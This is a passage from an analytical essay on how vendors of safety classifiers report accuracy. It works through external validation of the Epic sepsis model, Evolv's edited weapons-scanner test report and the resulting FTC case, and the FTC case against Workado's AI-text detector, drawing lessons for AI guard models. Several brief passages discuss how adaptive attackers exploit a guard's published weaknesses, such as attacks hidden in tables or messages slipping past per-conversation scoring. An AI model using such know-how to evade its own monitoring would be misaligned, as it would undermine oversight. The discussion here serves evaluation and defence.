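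Some students also objected that preregistration would take too much time or limit creativity, and one said that it can be hard to know the best metric in advance. The blog post *Don't Interfere with my Art* quotes a broader objection from a talk, that most scientific progress comes from unexpected results and that preregistration should therefore not be the general rule. This is a reasonable defence of exploration, but a weak argument against setting a pass mark for a finished product, because a vendor that wants to tell customers how well its guard works is no longer exploring. Gallitto and colleagues' method leaves developers free to explore until they freeze the model.

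A more serious objection is that preregistration can make bad tests look rigorous. A vendor can register a poor metric or unrepresentative data and follow its plan perfectly. It can also lie about what it did before registering. Jessica Hullman, in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about the paper she co-wrote, calls preregistration "still an honor system" and warns against treating it as a stamp of good science. She wonders whether teaching readers not to take performance figures at face value might be better. Buyers of guard models would benefit from that advice too, but they cannot learn from scepticism alone whether an advertised 95% means 90% or 30% on their own traffic.

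Hofman and colleagues expect preregistration to help most where new data are hard to obtain. They argue that when a deployed system continually receives new data, practitioners will probably discover eventually that a model was overfitted to its test. A company can compare a sales forecast with actual sales, but overfitting in a guard model is much harder to discover this way. As Leong points out, deployed safety systems seldom receive correct labels in real time, and an attack that the guard missed may look to the operator like a harmless prompt.

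## The Epic sepsis model and external validation in medicine

Hospitals usually find out which patients fell ill, so researchers can check a medical alarm against what happened. They have done this repeatedly for the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Its maker reported good accuracy and hundreds of hospitals adopted it, but outside researchers then found it much less accurate. The outside results also vary widely, partly because the researchers counted in different ways.

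### The maker's figure and the Michigan test

Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, released the model's first version in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that weighs facts about a patient, such as test results and medicines, and turns them into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

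Epic told its customers that its sepsis model's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that this range is a 95% interval with no central estimate, and that it comes from a document that only people with institutional access can open.

In 2021 a University of Michigan team published a test of the Epic sepsis model on 38,455 stays in the university's health system from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or about 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64). Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% at the hospital's threshold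 of 6. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 cases of sepsis. Staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one real case.

The alerts identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. The researchers stressed that this was only 7% of the sepsis cases. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a statement from Epic stressing that staff might otherwise have missed these 183 people. Both descriptions are accurate, but a hospital deciding whether to use the alert would also want to know that alerts occurred in 38 hospital stays for every such patient identified.

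Epic objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up with a low threshold, and that a higher one would suit doctors and nurses better. The hospital used the tested threshold for its real alerts, however, and it was within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already caught only a third of the cases and would then have caught even fewer. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUROC, which does not depend on it.

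Part of the gap also comes from how sepsis was defined. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores produced after clinicians had intervened. Singh says Epic's definition is imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients, though he does not call its analysis wrong.

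There is no evidence in this case that Epic knew of a bad external result and hid it. The bad result came from a customer with enough data and staff to run its own test. Epic also denied keeping the model secret, pointing out that customers could see the formula and the accuracy figures. That is disclosure, but only to customers, so researchers elsewhere could not check the figures.

### Scores from before clinicians acted

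A sepsis alert is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether the first version worked that early. They used 77,582 stays at the same Michigan centre and took each patient's highest score up to three different cut-off points:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
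|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids and two blood tests. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. Such orders can be inputs to the score, so a high score may partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that information about the answer is in the model's inputs. Early scores also use fewer test results, which may explain some of the fall.

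In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), study lead Jenna Wiens says the leak may have been unintentional. A developer who included all the scores could have published 0.87 in good faith.

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found a similar problem across 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The positive predictive value was 7.6% if an alert counted as correct only when sepsis followed within six hours, and 31.4% if sepsis at any time during the visit or hospital stay counted, which treats late alerts as correct. The alerts were live during the study and may have prompted some of the orders that define sepsis,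 so these figures may be somewhat off.

### Variation between hospitals

Patel and colleagues pooled the published external AUROCs for the first version and got 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70). They give the total as 922,754 patients, but it is a count of hospital stays or visits. The two Michigan samples also overlap in time, so some stays probably appear twice.

The model's AUROCs at the 11 sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. Nine of the sites were hospitals in a single network. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in the study of those nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

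Patel and colleagues estimated I², the share of variation between results that comes from real differences rather than chance, at 99.7%. I² tends to be high when samples are this large, because chance then causes little of the variation, but a range of 0.54 to 0.72 is also wide in practical terms.

The interval from 0.61 to 0.70 describes the average site, but a hospital considering the model needs to know how well it might work at its own site. A rough calculation from the 11 results gives a 95% range of about 0.50 to 0.80 for the next hospital, if it resembles those already tested. The model could therefore be nearly useless there or fairly good.

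The pool of studies may also be biased. Patel and colleagues left out studies that gave no AUROC, including the Houston one, and warn that hospitals with poor results may be less likely to publish them. But academics have their own reasons to publish failures.

The gap between Epic's own figures and external results varied across its other models. Its deterioration index had a pooled external AUROC of 0.79, against 0.80 in Epic's documents. The AUROC fell slightly for a model that predicts readmission, from 0.73 to 0.70, but much more for one that predicts death, from 0.89 to 0.76. A buyer therefore can't correct a vendor's figures by subtracting a standard amount.

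### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits in four American health systems. To compare them, they chose the threshold at which the model caught 60% of cases in each:

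| Health system | AUROC | Threshold needed | Positive predictive value | Alerts per correct one, 4-hour window | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 69 | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 60 | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 24 | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 43 | 20% |

This time the external results matched Epic's own. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, although Wong and colleagues' source for those figures is a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees. The new version also beat the old one at every site. Its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

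The burden of alerts remained high. The positive predictive values in the table count each hospital visit once, but if every score above the threshold counts as an alert, and an alert is correct only when sepsis follows within four hours, there were between 24 and 69 alerts for each correct one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce their number, but most of those left would still be false. Hospitals also can't copy each other's thresholds, since Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan.

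The last column of the table helps interpret the headline sensitivity. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model had missed all of them, its sensitivity there would have been about 42% instead of 60%. All four health systems had tuned the model to their own patients, so the results don't show how it performs without tuning. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

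### Counting by patient or by prediction

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of the Epic sepsis model without local tuning in the three hospitals of the Tufts system, near Boston. They used 31,951 stays and visits from late 2024, 1,049 of them with sepsis. Staff did not see the model's scores. The researchers analysed the data in two ways.

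Tuttle and colleagues' first analysis counted each stay once. It used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, the positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alarms for every correct one.

The second analysis assessed every patient hourly, starting two hours after admission. For each hour, it compared the highest score from the previous two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight, then averaged the results across the hours. The AUROC was 0.62 and the positive predictive value was about 4%, or 24 false alarms for every correct one.

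Counting results by patient can make a model look better than counting them by prediction. Suppose the model raises nine alerts about a patient on Monday and Tuesday and a tenth on Wednesday, three hours before sepsis begins. Counting by patient gives one success, while counting by prediction gives nine false alarms and one correct alert. Among the real patients, those without sepsis also tended to leave much sooner, after a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days, so the model had less time to raise a false alarm about them.

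Hospitals often let staff mute an alert they think is false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after every alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They suggest that muting after early false alarms silenced later correct alerts. The software around a model can therefore change its measured performance even though the model stays the same.

The second method's result depends on the two-hour and eight-hour windows, and Tuttle and colleagues say that neither method fully solves the problem. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They tested a version trained on local data at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, also in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.89 by visit and 0.84 by prediction, again with an eight-hour window. Local training, the way Tuttle and colleagues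 averaged over the hours, or both may explain the difference from Tufts.

Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC across 198,494 visits was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. The mix of patients had an even larger effect. In about two thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and few of those patients had sepsis. With the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUROC was only 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. A vendor could therefore raise its model's score by including many people who are obviously not very ill, just as the maker of a safety classifier could by adding many plainly harmless prompts.

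If a rule requires only "the" external result, a vendor can choose among all these figures. The rule would have to specify what counts as one case, which outcome counts as correct and how soon it must follow, which people or prompts belong in the test, and which version and settings the vendor tests. It should also require the number of false alarms per correct alert, counted as the people handling the alerts will receive them. For a guard, the vendor could count either messages or whole conversations as cases. A guard that flags one message in every attack would have a perfect catch rate by conversation, even if it let through the message that did the damage.

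### How often medical models fail or go untested

Algorithms commonly perform worse on external data, but the drop is often modest. A systematic review cited in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* found that 80% of algorithms did worse on external test sets, and 24% did worse by more than 10%. Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, compared internal and external results for the 77 studies where this was possible. Performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, and 17 studies had losses of more than 10%.

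These averages cover only models with reported external tests, and only 31% of the studies in the second review had any external validation. Selective reporting could therefore hide a larger average fall.

The results also vary between similar tasks. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* lists models for detecting Parkinson's disease from scans, speech, handwriting and other signals. One brain-scan model had an accuracy of 96.4% internally and 98.2% at an outside hospital. A speech model's AUROC fell from 0.98 internally to 0.78 externally. Researchers also tested a model that reads the brain's electrical activity on data from a second site, but they reported only an internal score of 100% and no separate figure for the external data.

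Public evidence is also limited for products that the FDA has authorised. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the public documents for 903 AI devices listed up to August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9%), stated that there had been none for 218 (24.1%), and gave no indication either way for the remaining 180 (19.9%). Among the summaries that reported a study, only 36% gave the sensitivity, 16% gave the AUROC, and about half did not state the study's design. A clinical performance study is not necessarily an external validation, so the share of devices with a published external result may be lower than 55.9%.

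One reason is the FDA's 510(k) route, which 97% of these devices took. It requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that the older device may have had little testing, so gaps in the evidence can pass from one product to the next.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, tracked recalls of the same 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of those with a reported clinical study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those whose documents did not say. These differences are based on only 43 recalls, and devices that included hardware had a much higher recall rate than pure software. After adjustment for such factors, the estimated risk of recall for devices with missing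 information was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which is compatible with no effect. Many recalls also concerned how people used the device rather than its accuracy. The study is therefore weak evidence that publishing a test makes a product safer.

### The argument for testing locally instead

The most serious objection to a duty to publish external results comes from within medicine. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurement methods vary from place to place and change over time. A good external result from Houston in 2023 is weak evidence of how a model will perform in Boston in 2026. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef and colleagues (2023) go further and propose that each hospital test a model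 on its own patients before switching it on and repeat the test regularly while the model is in use.

The sepsis results support much of this. The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, and no vendor could have used Emory's data to tell Michigan that it needed a threshold of 14. Patel and colleagues likewise advise hospitals to run a model silently before relying on it, as the Tufts and Mass General Brigham researchers did.

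But local tests come too late to help a hospital choose between two products, because it has not yet installed either. Once it has bought one, it may have too few sepsis cases to test it well. A hospital with 5,000 stays a year, 3% of them with sepsis, would have 150 cases after a year. If it found a sensitivity of 60%, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. Tuning takes even more data, as Epic recommends at least 35,000 visits for the second version. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without any local validation.

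According to an editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study and quoted by Fierce Healthcare, more of the responsibility falls on developers if hospitals find complex models too hard to test themselves. Developers should then either publish how and where a model performed or give others the means to check it.

A hospital's own test also shows only how the model performs at that hospital. A hospital that measured an AUROC of 0.72 could not tell from that result that another had measured 0.54. A vendor that collected its customers' results would see the whole range. Patients and regulators cannot run local tests, so they depend on what others publish. The United States adopted and later repealed a rule on disclosing how makers had validated clinical software.

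Published results therefore help people decide whether to buy or allow a product, and local tests help a hospital decide whether to switch it on and at what threshold. The objection still counts against any rule that lets vendors call a product "validated" after one good test, and in favour of a rule that requires them to publish results from several named types of site, with dates and the range across sites.

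### Reporting guidelines

Medical researchers already have a standard for reporting such tests. TRIPOD+AI, a guideline published in 2024, lists what papers on prediction models should include. Among other things, researchers should describe the data they used to build the model and the data they used to test it, explain how the two differ, define the outcome, and give performance figures with confidence intervals. They should also say where readers can find the study's protocol and registration, or state that there were none. The guideline covers reporting, so a paper can follow it without including any external validation.

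Wong and colleagues and Dutta and colleagues say they followed TRIPOD+AI, and their papers give enough detail for readers to work out how many patients the headline figures leave out. Reporting elsewhere is less complete. Patel and colleagues could not compare calibration (how well predicted risks match the share of patients who actually fall ill) because most of the 22 studies they reviewed did not report it. The missing external figures for Parkinson's models are another example. Neither review measured compliance with TRIPOD+AI, and many of the papers they covered came out before it, but both reviews show that journals have often accepted incomplete results.

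The guideline also applies only to research papers. Epic gave its figures for the first version in a document for customers and those for the second in an online meeting, so no journal editor could have asked for more detail. Makers of guard models mostly publish in model cards and on company websites, so they too could ignore a guideline for authors unless buyers or regulators insisted on it.

### Guard models and adaptive attackers

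Like the sepsis alert, guard models look for rare cases, raise frequent false alarms and use thresholds that suit one site but not another. Leakage is also possible. For example, if a guard's test data include the language model's replies, the guard may learn to flag a prompt because the model has already refused it.

The main difference between sepsis models and safety classifiers is that attackers adapt. An attacker who reads about a classifier's weakness can exploit it at once, whereas patients' symptoms don't change because researchers have published what a sepsis alert misses. A classifier's external result may therefore go out of date much faster than a sepsis model's. A vendor that discloses a failure also has to withhold the details of the attack, which is unnecessary in medicine.

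Using a model in a hospital does change the data it is tested on, though not through hostile intent. Wong and colleagues point out that alerts may have led staff to order more cultures and antibiotics. Because those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, this could have made the model look more accurate than it was.

Many medical researchers prefer local testing, but it is harder for buyers of guards than for hospitals. Buyers seldom learn which attacks their guard missed, so they have to rely more on the vendor's published results. Vendors can test more easily than Epic could. Wong and colleagues needed between two and 17 months of patient data from each health system, while a vendor can run thousands of new prompts through its guard in a day. Vendors therefore have less excuse for advertising old results.

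## The edited test report on Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies, an American company that makes AI weapons scanners, knew that its scanner had missed many large knives in an outside test, whereas Epic may not have known how badly its sepsis model would do elsewhere. An Evolv employee had deleted that finding from a draft of the test report.

The scanner, Evolv Express, checks people for weapons at the entrances to schools, stadiums and other venues. They walk between two pillars without emptying their pockets, and the scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to measure the size, shape and composition of what they are carrying. Software compares the measurements with the "signatures" of weapons and raises an alarm if it finds a match, so the scanner is a safety classifier for objects. The customer chooses a sensitivity setting, which works like an operating threshold. Evolv's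 chief executive said that the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", as quoted in BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*.

### Two reports of one test

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, ran the test in October 2021. Three security professionals assessed the scanners at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, as the crowd arrived for a soccer match. For each requirement, they gave the scanner a 0 if it failed, a 1 if it partially met the requirement, and a 3 if it met the requirement and they had no improvements to suggest. In March 2022, Evolv announced an overall score of 2.84 out of 3.

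The full report, which NCS4 did not publish, gave the scanner a score of 1.3 for detecting large knives. BBC News reported that the scanner missed 42% of large knives in 24 walkthroughs and that the evaluators recommended "full transparency to potential customers". IPVM, a research firm that covers security equipment, obtained the full report through a public records request. According to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*, the university released it by mistake. The full report is 52 pages long, compared with 25 for the public version.

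The public report combined the knife score with seven others into a single score of 2.7 for detecting weapons that contain iron. IPVM points out that two of those seven came from tests that did little more than check that the lights and the basic software worked. The seven must have averaged about 2.9, so even a zero for knives would have left the category at about 2.5. A zero would have lowered the overall score even less, from 2.84 to about 2.81, if that score was a plain average of the 41 areas that Evolv says the test covered.

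The knife requirement also had no pass mark. The scanner had to be able to detect iron-containing knives more than five inches long, but the requirement didn't specify what share of them it had to catch. The 1.3 is therefore the evaluators' judgement, since no detection rate was set for a score of 3.

### Who paid and who edited

IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* draws on more than 1,000 pages of e-mails and documents suggesting that NCS4 was not the "trusted, fully independent third party" Evolv described. A draft service agreement names Evolv as the test's sponsor, at a fixed price that the documents do not give. Two people familiar with the costs estimated it at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, at a listed price of $10,000 each. The public report disclosed none of these payments.

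Evolv's announcement acknowledged that it had developed the criteria with NCS4. The e-mails show that Evolv filled in NCS4's template, revised it several times and sent the final version the day before the test. When the list of criteria looked short, an NCS4 director encouraged Evolv to add features it often showed in sales demonstrations.

NCS4 sent Evolv a draft report in December 2021, and an Evolv executive replied that the results appeared "lower than expected". In January, the company began returning drafts with tracked changes. BBC News found that an employee had deleted the score of 1.3, the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected" and a statement that the system could not detect every knife. Evolv then sent separate drafts of a public and a private report. IPVM counted at least 14 drafts in all. The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked whether NCS4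 could delete a score of 2.3 for the audible alarm, but NCS4 kept it.

NCS4 replied that Evolv had not edited the report directly and that the tracked changes were only a way to collect feedback. It said that it had not altered any individual ratings and that the evaluators had approved every change to their comments. Evolv said that such commentary was standard practice and that it had never requested changes to scores. The second claim is hard to reconcile with its marketing chief's request. Evolv did not dispute the private report's conclusions. These replies are partly right, because the full report kept the knife score, but Evolv gained control over who could read that report.

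NCS4 also said that its exercises lack the controls needed for validation and that its reports do not validate a product's capabilities. Evolv had advertised the report as "third party validation". Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reports that Evolv made a similar claim in 2024, saying that a British company, Metrix NDT, had "tested and validated" its system. Metrix NDT confirmed the testing but denied that it had validated anything.

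A test can still be useful when the vendor pays for it. Anthropic also paid for the test of Claude Code, but it had no access to the scenarios beforehand. According to *Operational Exercise*, NCS4's current description of its service, vendors help define the criteria, review the draft and receive the final report. To judge a commissioned test, a buyer needs to know who paid, who wrote the criteria and who could change or withhold the report.

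### What 24 walkthroughs can show

A 42% miss rate over 24 walkthroughs means the scanner missed ten knives. The 95% Wilson interval for the true miss rate is about 24% to 61%. Narrowing it to plus or minus five percentage points would take about 370 independent walkthroughs.

Even this wide interval is valid only if the walkthroughs were independent, and they probably were not. IPVM reports that the scanner never detected some of the knives. If the testers carried each knife through several times, the result depends heavily on which knives they picked. IPVM also gives the overall detection rate as 53%, while NBC Chicago gives 58%. Ten misses in 24 attempts means 14 detections, or 58%, but no number of detections in 24 attempts rounds to 53%. IPVM's figure may be an average across types of knife or cover a different set of attempts.

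The test is still large enough to refute the advertising. If the scanner missed only 10% of large knives, the chance of ten or more misses in 24 independent attempts would be about one in 19,000. A claim to detect all weapons is false if even one kind of knife regularly gets through. According to IPVM, the test used one of the highest sensitivity settings, so a venue with a lower setting should expect to miss more. But nobody can use the 42% miss rate to predict how many of students' knives would get through at a particular school, or how a later version of the software would perform.

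The test also measured false alarms poorly, because NCS4 did not include laptops, umbrellas or other large harmless objects. NCS4 warned in its draft report that such objects "will" cause false alerts, but an Evolv executive changed the word to "may".

### The stabbing in Utica

The school board in Utica, New York, bought Evolv scanners for 13 schools in March 2022, the month the public report came out. According to Blad (2023), they cost $3.7 million. On 31 October, a student at Proctor High School stabbed an 18-year-old schoolmate several times with a knife that the scanners had not detected. BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* (2023) says the knife was more than nine inches long, while the US government later said seven. The district replaced that school's scanners with ten metal detectors, but at first kept the scanners at the other schools because it could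 not afford to replace them. Staff later found three more knives on students at those schools, each time because someone had reported the student. The district then decided to phase the scanners out.

Publishing the knife score might not have prevented the stabbing. Brian Nolan, who became acting superintendent afterwards, told WIBX 950, a local radio station, that Evolv had clearly told the district at the outset that the system was not designed to detect knives. Nolan said his predecessor nevertheless assured the board that the system would stop all weapons, and the board approved the purchase. If Nolan is right, the district bought the scanners despite a warning. The attacker might also have got a knife past some other system.

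Nolan's account does show a weakness in private disclosure. The warning reached an administrator but apparently not the board members who voted, and they had no published knife score to check his assurance against. The victim later sued Evolv, alleging that it had misrepresented its technology (Louisville Public Media, *N.Y. student sues company that makes JCPS’ new weapons detectors*, 2023). Evolv broadly denied the allegations in a statement to ABC News.

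### The Federal Trade Commission's case

In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, sued Evolv for deceptive marketing and announced a settlement at the same time. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the two counts. In the first, the FTC alleged that the scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity settings, and that at higher settings the false-positive rate rose to as much as 50%. At that rate, a school with 1,000 students would have to check about 500 unarmed students every morning. According to the FTC, the rate reached 50% in Utica after officials raised the sensitivity in response to the stabbing.

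In its second count, the FTC alleged that Evolv had called the NCS4 test independent without disclosing that the company had helped design it, had worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings from the report and had sponsored luncheons at NCS4 conferences. The agency thus treated the way a company presents a test as a possible deception, separate from any false claim about the product.

A judge approved the settlement on 5 December 2024, and Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), covers claims about detection, false alarms and "testing, or the results of any testing". Evolv may make such claims only if they are not misleading and it has reliable evidence that, considered alongside all other relevant evidence, supports them. The same legal standard matters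 in the FTC's case against the maker of an AI-text detector. Under this standard, it is risky for Evolv to advertise a good test while ignoring a bad one. But the order does not require Evolv to publish any test, so it can comply by saying less.

Some schools could also cancel their contracts within 60 days and owe nothing for the period after cancellation, though they got no refund of earlier fees. The offer covered schools and districts that had signed between April 2022 and June 2023, except those that had bought 15 or more scanners, run a pilot of at least 30 days first, or added scanners more than 45 days after deploying the first ones. If Utica signed when its board bought the system in March 2022, it missed the window by days or weeks. The FTC also dictated the wording of the notice to customers, which said the agency considered some of Evolv's marketing misleading but did not mention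 knives or the NCS4 test.

Even this remedy was legally uncertain. Another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, supported the complaint but argued that the FTC had no power to give customers a right to cancel (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2024). Ferguson thought the provision was lawful but at the very edge of the agency's authority.

Evolv responded that the FTC had challenged its past marketing and not the "core efficacy" of its products, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. The case was about advertising, but the first count rested on the allegation that the scanners missed weapons. In April 2026, the company agreed to pay $15 million to investors who said it had misled them about matters including testing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026).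 SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports that Evolv still gained 70 new customers in a single quarter of 2026.

### Whether published weaknesses help attackers

Evolv still keeps the full report confidential. According to its *NCS4 Full Report Request*, the company offers the report, under a non-disclosure agreement, to "qualified security professionals" directly responsible for deploying the scanner. Evolv told the BBC that publishing more would give people "a blueprint" for getting past security.

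This argument deserves to be taken seriously because people who want to get a weapon past a scanner can choose which weapon to bring. If they know what the scanner misses, they can bring that, and its average detection rate won't stop them. Uncertainty also deters people, since a student who believes a knife will set off the alarm may leave it at home even if the belief is wrong. Publication would expose every site that uses the scanners on the same day, and schools cannot quickly replace millions of dollars' worth of equipment. The vendor can instead warn its customers in confidence. BBC News accepted part of this reasoning, since it published the miss rate but withheld the types of knife and the details about explosives.

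The BBC's choice shows that disclosure can stop short of a blueprint:

| What the vendor publishes | Use to a buyer | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| An overall score of 2.84 | Little, because it hides the weak category | Almost none |
| Ten of 24 large knives missed | Shows that the venue needs another check for knives | Some, but a knife still set off the alarm more often than not |
| The knives that the scanner never detected | Helps the venue design that check | A great deal |

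Confidentiality is reasonable for the last row. Disclosing the middle row helps attackers a little, since it could lead them to bring a knife instead of a gun, but it helps buyers much more. A school that knows about the weakness can search bags, use metal detectors, or raise the scanners' sensitivity and hire staff to handle the extra alarms. Security doesn't justify keeping the payments or Evolv's part in writing the criteria confidential, because knowing about them wouldn't help an attacker.

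Private disclosure reaches too few people to replace publication. School board members and parents are unlikely to count as qualified security professionals, and a customer who has signed a non-disclosure agreement cannot warn a neighbouring district. Access to Evolv's newer test reports is similarly limited. Evolv says authorised bodies can request some of them from the testers, and customers and prospective customers can see another under a non-disclosure agreement. Evolv could fairly reply that the evaluators asked for transparency towards potential customers, not the public. But even a potential customer who has seen only the 2.84 score has little reason to suspect that the full report contains anything worse.

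Attackers may also discover the weakness themselves. Nolan told BBC News that the Utica students caught with knives all said they had simply walked through the scanners, so students in such a school may know about the weakness before the board does.

The need for secrecy can justify keeping quiet about a weakness, but it doesn't justify advertising that contradicts what the company knows. Evolv apparently told Utica that the scanner did not reliably detect knives, and it could have said so publicly without specifying which blades the scanner missed.

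Software companies face the same conflict and often resolve it through coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker and agrees to wait, often for 90 days, before publishing. The maker uses the time to release a fix, but can't hide the flaw indefinitely because of the deadline. A flaw in a scanner may have no quick fix, so the delay would have to give customers time to add other checks. Evolv received the draft results in December 2021, so a 90-day delay would have ended in March 2022, the month NCS4 published its report without the knife score.

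The same approach would suit guard models. For example, a vendor could publish the catch rate for attacks hidden in tables but withhold the working prompts until it had retrained the guard. It would gain less than Evolv from hiding the entire weak category, because an attacker can often try thousands of prompts from home, while testing a scanner means carrying a weapon past a security officer each time.

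## The US order against Workado's AI-text detector

Evolv's bad result stayed hidden until a university released it by mistake. In the FTC's later case against Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, the students who built the model had already posted its bad result on the public web.

Workado sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The tool is a safety classifier only in a loose sense, but its errors can do harm, for example if a teacher relies on it to accuse an honest student of cheating. Unlimited use cost $49 a month from September 2023 to August 2024. The company advertised the detector as 98% accurate (98.3% in some places) on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays.

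### Where the 98% and the 53% came from

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado used a model that two students in Norway had developed for an undergraduate thesis and posted on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Workado did not train or adjust it further. The students had trained it only on research abstracts, half of them written by people and half by ChatGPT. Their thesis, Sivesind and Winje's *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, reports 98.2% accuracy on abstracts of the same kind. Workado ran no tests of its own and based its claim on the students' results for academic text.

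The students had also tested the model on other kinds of writing:

| Students' test | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on research abstracts | 98.2% |
| Best accuracy on non-academic text, human and AI-written | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-written non-academic text caught | 53.2% |

The 53.2% is therefore a true-positive rate, meaning that the detector missed nearly half of the non-academic AI-written text. The FTC's announcement of the case called it the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", and an FTC official said that the detector did no better than a coin toss. That is roughly right for someone who submits only AI-written text, which is how the complaint uses the comparison, but wrong for a mix of human and AI-written text. If the two non-academic results, 53.2% and 74.5%, come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, the detector correctly cleared about 96% of the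 human ones, because 74.5% is the average of 53.2% and 95.8%. A coin toss would clear only half of them.

The privacy group EPIC (2025) made a similar mistake in a letter supporting the case that described the Epic sepsis model's AUROCs as accuracy. A rule requiring vendors to publish an external result would have to specify the measure, since even a regulator and a consumer advocate can confuse one measure with another.

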